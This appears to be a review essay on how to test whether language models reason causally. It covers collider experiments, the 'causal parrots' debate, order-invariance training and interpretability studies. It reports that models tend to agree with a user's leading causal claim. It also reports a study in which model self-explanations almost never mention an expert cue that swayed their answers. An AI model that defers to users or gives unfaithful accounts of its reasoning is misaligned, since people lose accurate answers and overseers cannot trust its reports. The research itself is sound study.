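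Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite research in which people first trusted a confident eyewitness more than a cautious one, then began to discount that confidence as they learned that it didn't match the witness's accuracy. It is unclear how much experience readers of AI explanations would need to do the same. In a study by Marusich and colleagues, explanations increased participants' reliance on wrong predictions across 20 decisions, even though participants were told after each decision whether they had been right.

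## What a pass or a fail shows about causal reasoning

Testers usually want to know more than a score. They want to know whether a language model reasons causally, meaning that it works out its explanation from something that does the job of a causal model. The argument from a test result to that conclusion has three steps:

1. A system that reasons causally about a story gives explanations that stay the same under irrelevant edits and change correctly under relevant ones.
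2. This language model's explanations do, or do not, behave that way.
3. So this language model does, or does not, reason causally.

If step 1 had no exceptions, a failure would show that a system does not reason causally, but a pass would not show that it does, because other kinds of system might pass too. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tries to rule out this possibility for the reasons that language models write down. It argues that a reason that captures the true cause of an answer keeps leading to right answers on similar questions, while a spurious reason fails on some of them. But this works only if the similar questions include some where the spurious reason gives a wrong answer. For example, someone who follows the alarm light in the greenhouse explains every backup-supply story correctly.

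Step 1 also has exceptions, so a pass and a fail both change the probabilities without settling the question. Suppose a tester starts out thinking it equally likely that a model reasons causally or uses shortcuts, and that a causal reasoner would pass the whole test 80% of the time. The tester's confidence that the model reasons causally should then change as follows:

| Chance that a shortcut user passes | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
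|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 18% |
| 70% | 53% | 40% |

If shortcut users pass easily, the result hardly matters.

### Failing despite having the ability

A language model could have the right causal links available and not use them, just as people who know long multiplication still make mistakes. GPT-4o did this with the stories from Yamin and colleagues, where its direct answers often contradicted causal links it could list correctly.

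Social pressure can also produce failures. *T3* (2026), a benchmark of causal judgment, found that leading models tend either to agree with the user or to avoid a judgment by calling the question ambiguous. If a user asks, "It was the alarm light that killed them, wasn't it?", a model that agrees may be deferring to the user rather than misunderstanding the greenhouse. The tester can check by asking the same question neutrally.

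The subject matter of the questions also affects the results. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) measured how often models answer a question about an intervention as if it were about an association. For the three models tested on both benchmarks, this error was about three times as common on CLadder as on a benchmark with more familiar subject matter. More capable models made it less often on both. We can't tell from the error rates alone whether the models lack a general ability and rely on knowledge of familiar subjects, or have the ability but use it less reliably on abstract material.

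A slip should become rarer when the model can write out its reasoning, and should affect different items in different runs. If a model makes the same mistake in every run and with every wording, even when it writes out its reasoning, it probably lacks the ability, at least for problems of that type.

### People on the same problems

People reason about causes, but they systematically depart from the norms of causal inference. Psychologists often study these departures with a collider, a causal structure in which two independent causes share an effect.

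Suppose a greenhouse heater shuts off if the fuse blows or if the gardener switches it off, and each happens independently on one night in ten. If we find the heater off, the chance that the fuse has blown is 53%. If we then learn that the gardener switched it off, the chance falls back to 10%, because the switch already explains why the heater is off, an effect called explaining away. If we don't know whether the heater is off, learning what the gardener did should not change our estimate for the fuse.

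In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) compared four language models with 48 undergraduates from an earlier experiment. The problems described colliders, in which two causes share an effect, and were set in economics, sociology and the weather. In one, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely one variable was to have a particular value, given information about the others.

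The students explained away only weakly. They also rated one cause as more likely when they learned that the other was present, even though the causes were independent. GPT-3.5 made this mistake more strongly than the students did, while GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided it. But none of the models fully reproduced explaining away. Gemini clearly lowered its rating of one cause when the other was present, but hardly raised it when the other was absent. Claude raised its rating whether the other cause was present or absent.

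The researchers then fitted a causal model to each set of answers. The model had three parameters: how common the causes were, how strongly they acted, and how much the effect depended on other factors.

| | Correlation with the students' answers | Correlation with the fitted causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Students | | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.88 |
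| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Three of the language models fitted the causal model better than the students did. Part of the gap may come from the slider the students used to answer, which started at 50 and could have drawn their answers towards the middle. Even if the slider had no effect, the students' worse fit would not show that they don't reason causally.

One account of their errors shows how a reasoner can have the right causal model and still go wrong. In this account, people begin by imagining a situation in which everything is present or everything is absent, then move step by step to other possibilities. This procedure gives the right probabilities if the number of steps is unlimited, but with only a few steps the answers stay close to the starting point, where the two causes are both present or both absent. The best fit was about four steps for the students and between 26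 and 44 for the language models.

Weak explaining away may not even be an error. In a later study, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, used this formula for the chance of the effect:

P(E = 1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 when the corresponding cause is present and 0 when it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that the effect happens without either. Suppose each cause is present half the time. If each cause always produces the effect and nothing else does (m₁ = m₂ = 1 and b = 0), then once the effect has occurred, the chance that one cause is present is 100% when the other is absent and 50% when the other is present. If each cause works half the time and b is 0.3, the two chances are 68% and 56%. That 12-point gap is close to the gap of about 10 points in the students' answers.

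The students may therefore have assumed that the stated causes were unreliable and that others existed, which is reasonable in sociology. The problems did not tell them whether to ignore unmentioned causes. This does not excuse their other error, treating independent causes as connected, but it shows that a tester can mistake a different reading of the problem for bad reasoning.

### The causal parrots argument

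A table that pairs stories with explanations would pass any test whose stories it contained. A tester can defeat a simple table by varying the stories. A story with 40 sentences, each with two possible wordings, has 2⁴⁰ versions, or about a trillion. But a language model could still pass without reasoning if it had stored many small causal facts, such as that frost kills plants, rather than whole stories.

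Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models repeat causal facts stated in their training text. For example, a scientist can infer from temperature readings in cities and on mountains that air gets colder with altitude, while a language model can pick up the same fact from Wikipedia. In their view, learning the fact from the readings is arguably what we mean by understanding it, and learning it from the article does not provide that understanding.

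They give three reasons why a language model cannot be causal:

- It learns only from text, so it never sees the measurements from which someone could infer a mechanism.
- Its design contains no explicit causal assumptions, such as the rules of the greenhouse model.
- Observations alone cannot settle questions about interventions, as Bareinboim and colleagues proved.

Language models often answer causal questions correctly, although these reasons alone suggest that they should fail. Zečević and colleagues explain this with a meta causal model, whose variables are facts about another causal model. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates, probably because wealth increases both. Nobody could establish the role of wealth from the figures for chocolate and laureates alone. But a language model trained on enough texts that say wealth drives both can correctly answer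 that eating more chocolate would not produce more laureates, because those texts already contain the causal conclusion.

"Causal Parrots" conjectures that a language model answers a causal question correctly exactly when the right answer is also the one that minimises its training error. Roughly, this means that the fact was in the training data and repeating it was the best way to predict the text. Proving this would require identifying the process that put causal facts into the training data, showing that those facts are the best answers by the training standard, and showing that models give them. The paper considers the first two tasks infeasible or extremely hard, so it tests only the third. The conjecture predicts a correct answer about a well-known fact, but a model that reasoned would give the same answer.

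Their tests included problems that need no knowledge of the world, such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten letters. GPT-3 answered 9 of 20 correctly and GPT-4 answered all 20. They suspect that GPT-4 had seen the questions in training, because they had already published an earlier version. They do not raise this suspicion about a second set, which used short chains with invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Without worked examples, GPT-4 got all six of these right and GPT-3 got none.

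Worked examples made the results harder to interpret. After seeing them, two other models each gave the same answer, "yes" or "no", to nearly every question, and always answering "yes" scores 75% on the letter chains. GPT-3 reached 100%, but Zečević and colleagues point out that it may only have copied the procedure in the examples.

### The strongest reply

The best reply to the argument is to test a model on a story whose causal rules are new and stated in full. The theorem about observations does not apply, because the model does not have to infer the rules from observations. Learning only from text is not an obstacle either, because the story supplies everything needed. A language model may have learned an equivalent of causal rules in training, even though its design has no explicit ones. Because the story's rules are new, the model cannot be recalling an answer it has read.

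Dettki, Wu and Rehder's later study comes close to this. They gave more than 20 language models the collider problems, then replaced every variable name with a random string, producing statements such as "high u8jzPde0Ig causes weak epfJBd0Kh8". They also inserted irrelevant sentences about interest rates and other subjects, and ran each version with and without step-by-step reasoning, for eight combinations.

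Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost identically in all eight, explaining away strongly and keeping the independent causes independent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, varied much more, but step-by-step reasoning made it much steadier. The researchers also fitted the formula above to a language model's answers on ten of the eleven problems and used it to predict the remaining one. For several language models, these predictions were about as accurate as they were for people, or more accurate. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) had earlier found explaining away in 27 of 30 models, using the original names.

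The training data contains nothing about what causes epfJBd0Kh8, so the models cannot have recited the answers. A procedure that accepts any names and answers eleven different questions consistently does much of what we would expect from a causal model, even if, as a defender of the parrot view could argue, the models learned it by reading many textbook problems of the same form and just fill in the names. There is little evidence about how general the procedure is, because a collider is only one causal structure. A good fit to a causal formula also doesn't prove that the language model contains one, since a system can follow an equation without calculating it, as a thrown ball does.

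Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the stated causes as almost certain to produce their effects and gave almost no weight to unmentioned ones. That suits an invented story that lists every cause, but it could lead to overconfident explanations of real events.

Evidence from older or weaker models favours the parrot view more. Placeholder names lowered the accuracy of most of the models that Yu and Zhou tested on questions about interventions. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, distinguish retrieving causal knowledge (level 1) from deducing new causal knowledge (level 2). They tested four models on questions written from news published after January 1, 2024, which was later than the models' training data. All four did much worse on these than on older benchmarks, and Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% on the hard version. Chi and colleagues conclude that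 the models could only retrieve causal knowledge. But the hard version also deliberately includes misleading causal claims, so the difficulty of the questions could account for some of the drop.

Chi and colleagues also argue that a model trained to predict the next word will confuse the order of words with the order of causes. The results on the backward stories showed that this tendency is real, but it is avoidable. They concede that the same facts may appear in many different orders in a model's training data.

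Newer models make the broad form of the parrot view hard to defend. The open mathematics problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026 had no published solution to repeat. This shows that a language model can produce a correct answer that was not in its training data, although a proof is not a causal explanation. The conjecture about training error could be broadened to cover such cases by counting the use of learned general methods as repetition, but it would then no longer distinguish reciting from reasoning.

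### Learning to reason or learning the test

If A causes B and B causes C, it doesn't matter which fact a reader learns first. *Selective Enforcement of Order-Invariant Causal Reasoning in Language Models*, presented at a 2026 workshop at the ICLR machine learning conference, uses this principle in a training method and in the Textual Causal Invariance Test, which checks whether a language model reaches the same conclusions when the causal statements appear in a different order. Phi-3, a small open-weight model, scored 59% at first, modestly above chance. After light training that penalised preferences based on order, it scored 98% and did no worse on a set of unrelated tasks.

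The training targeted the same property as the test, so the rise to 98% mainly shows that the training worked as intended. The CLadder results are more interesting because Phi-3 was not trained on CLadder questions. Its accuracy improved significantly on counterfactual questions and did not fall on questions about associations or interventions.

Phi-3 may have been able to reason about counterfactuals all along, with its sensitivity to order getting in the way. That would fit earlier work, which found this sensitivity especially in questions about hypothetical outcomes. A general improvement in causal reasoning should also have helped with interventions. The "significant" improvement may also be small. CLadder has 3,792 counterfactual questions, according to *CRAwDAD* (2025), so even a rise from 50% to 52.3% would be statistically significant. CLadder's surface patterns are another reason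 for caution.

An earlier case shows that success after training can be misleading. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) gave models a list of correlations and asked which causal claims followed. Many of the 17 models did worse than random guessing. After training on such problems, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, an early language model, reached an F1 score of 94.7, where 100 means that it found every valid claim and accepted no invalid ones. On two altered versions of the test, one paraphrased and one with new variable names, it scored only 55.5 and 67.9. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) calls the original success "deceptive" because of these drops.

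The type of training may also matter. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) asked models what a piece of code would have produced under different conditions. Training on worked solutions from stronger models improved results on code with a familiar structure, but not on code with a new structure or on counterfactual maths problems. The gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it solutions to copy, carried over to the maths problems, although the training used only code.

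To find out what Phi-3 learned, a tester could use edits that the training did not cover:

- Structures other than the ones used in training, such as a collider or a chain of eight events.
- Other reformulations, such as the passive voice, renamed variables and stories told backwards.
- Reversed arrows. "B causes C, A causes B" describes the original situation in a different order, but "C causes B, B causes A" describes a different situation in nearly the same words.

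The reversed arrows are the most informative, because a model that had only learned to ignore order might treat all three descriptions alike. Lin and colleagues ran into a similar risk when they trained models for consistency. The reversed arrows follow the same principle as the paired questions from Wang and colleagues, which look similar but have opposite answers. If Phi-3 succeeded on all three types of edit, that would be good evidence that it had learned something about causal structure. Success on reordered statements alone would suggest that it had learned how to pass the test.

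The edits could also go beyond written stories. In Feng and Rudzicz's *CausalLink*, a language model intervenes on moving geometric shapes whose interactions follow rules generated for each test case, so facts about frost or smoking don't help.

### Looking inside the model

A model's behaviour can show that its explanation leaves out a cause without showing whether that cause influenced the explanation. In *What Would Falsify It?* (September 2026), Arshia Eftekharizadeh tried to settle this for self-explanations by measuring what happens inside small open-weight models.

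The study used 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence that gave a wrong option as a domain expert's conclusion. Without this cue, three models chose that option about 22% of the time. The cue raised that rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. In a separate turn, the models had to explain their choice. Three of the four models in the full study attributed it to the cue in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

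These rates are for explanations that stopped after 48 tokens. An automatic search missed eight mentions of the cue, and in seven the text broke off just before naming the expert. Longer explanations might therefore have mentioned the cue more often, though probably not often enough to close a gap of this size.

Eftekharizadeh then tried three methods for showing that the cue affects the explanation internally. Each produced an encouraging result, which he compared with a control.

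| Method | Encouraging result | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Find the parts of the network that carry the cue's effect | On one set of questions, a few parts carried 2.42 times as much as random parts | On another set, the ratio was 1.85, below the 2.0 required in advance |
| Copy activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage | The explanation's next-word probabilities moved by 0.194 | Copying from a run with a different cue moved them by 0.189 |
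| Find a pattern of activations that encodes the cue, then erase it | The pattern encoded the cue very accurately, and erasing it had an effect in one model | A pattern fitted to scrambled cue labels had 61% to 76% of that effect |

Most of the 0.194 shift in the copying result came simply from inserting activations from another run. Activations from a run with the wrong cue moved the probabilities almost as far. Without that control, the shift would look like evidence that information about the cue reached the explanation.

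The scrambled labels revealed a problem that a simpler control missed. In Llama 3.2 3B, erasing the cue's pattern had a larger effect than erasing a random pattern with similar statistics, so a researcher using only that simpler control would have reported a success. The effect was tiny, at 0.28% of the shift from changing the cue in the prompt. Of the other two models in the main comparison, one showed no measurable effect and the other an effect of about 0.01%.

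A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed one version of the test. In this version, Eftekharizadeh replaced the pattern's value with the one it would have had if the cue had named another option, rather than erasing the pattern. The resulting shift was in the expected direction, and the control patterns reproduced less than half of it in all six comparisons. But this edit changed the model's activations about three times as much as the edit to the scrambled pattern and about twelve times as much as the edit to the random pattern, and a larger edit may have a larger effect whatever it represents. When Eftekharizadeh erased the patterns instead, the edits were of similar size, and erasing the cue's pattern had no measurable effect. The shift could also have occurred because the different cue disagreed with the answer being explained.

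Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failures only that influence from the cue is "not established". The main test edited activations at only one text position and in one layer, chosen because the cue was easiest to read there. The cue could have affected the explanation through other positions or layers, or in a form that the fitted pattern did not capture. The sentence about the expert also stayed in the prompt, so the model could still use it when generating the explanation.

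Being able to read information from a network's activations is not evidence that the network uses it. The cue was almost as easy to read in Llama 3.2 1B as in Llama 3.2 3B, but it moved the smaller model's answers by only 30 points, compared with 64 for the larger one.

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) tested whether an answer depends on the reasoning written before it. They replaced the activations at the position of the written reasoning with activations from a run without reasoning, then compared the damage with that from the same replacement at random positions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082 and the much larger Phi-4 scored 0.0065. The researchers warn that a low score does not prove that the model ignored its reasoning, because the information may already have moved to other positions in earlier layers.

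Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, replaced the written steps with random ones. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.4% on addition but from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication, so the same model can depend on its written steps for one task and not for another. Fu and colleagues also found that models trained by reinforcement learning depended on their steps in a more orderly way than models trained to imitate others, and they describe this as better causal reasoning. But showing that an answer causally depends on written arithmetic does not show that the model can reason about causes.

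### What each result supports

None of these internal experiments tests whether a language model uses a causal model of a story. To test that, researchers could look for activations that represent the heater being off, then change them to represent the heater running. If the language model uses a causal model of the greenhouse, it should now explain that the plants lived because they were warm and describe the alarm light as dark. It should still describe the fuse as blown and the night as frosty, because an intervention on the heater does not alter the heater's causes. A scrambled edit of the same size should not have these effects.

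| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations stay the same after irrelevant edits | Those details don't affect the explanations | Whether the language model uses the story at all |
| Explanations also change correctly after selective edits to familiar stories | The language model can explain cases like these | Whether it relies on memorised facts or shortcuts |
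| Both results hold for new stories with new structures, including stories in which known shortcuts give wrong explanations | The explanations follow the stated causes across that range of stories | How the language model produces them |
| Changing an internal representation of one event changes the explanation as the causal rules require, and scrambled edits of equal size do not | The language model uses that representation as part of a causal model of the story | Whether it does so for other stories |
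| A self-explanation mentions influences that changed the answer and omits those that did not | The self-explanation is faithful for the influences tested | Whether the language model has access to its own processing or made a plausible guess |

A failure means only that the language model did not show the property under those conditions. If the model fails repeatedly across different wordings, runs and amounts of reasoning, it is more likely that it lacks the ability.

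The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with random names come closest to the evidence about new stories, but they are probability ratings, not explanations, and they cover only one structure. The patching experiment on lookup puzzles, described earlier, comes closest to the internal test for events, but its steps were lookups among invented facts rather than causes and effects.
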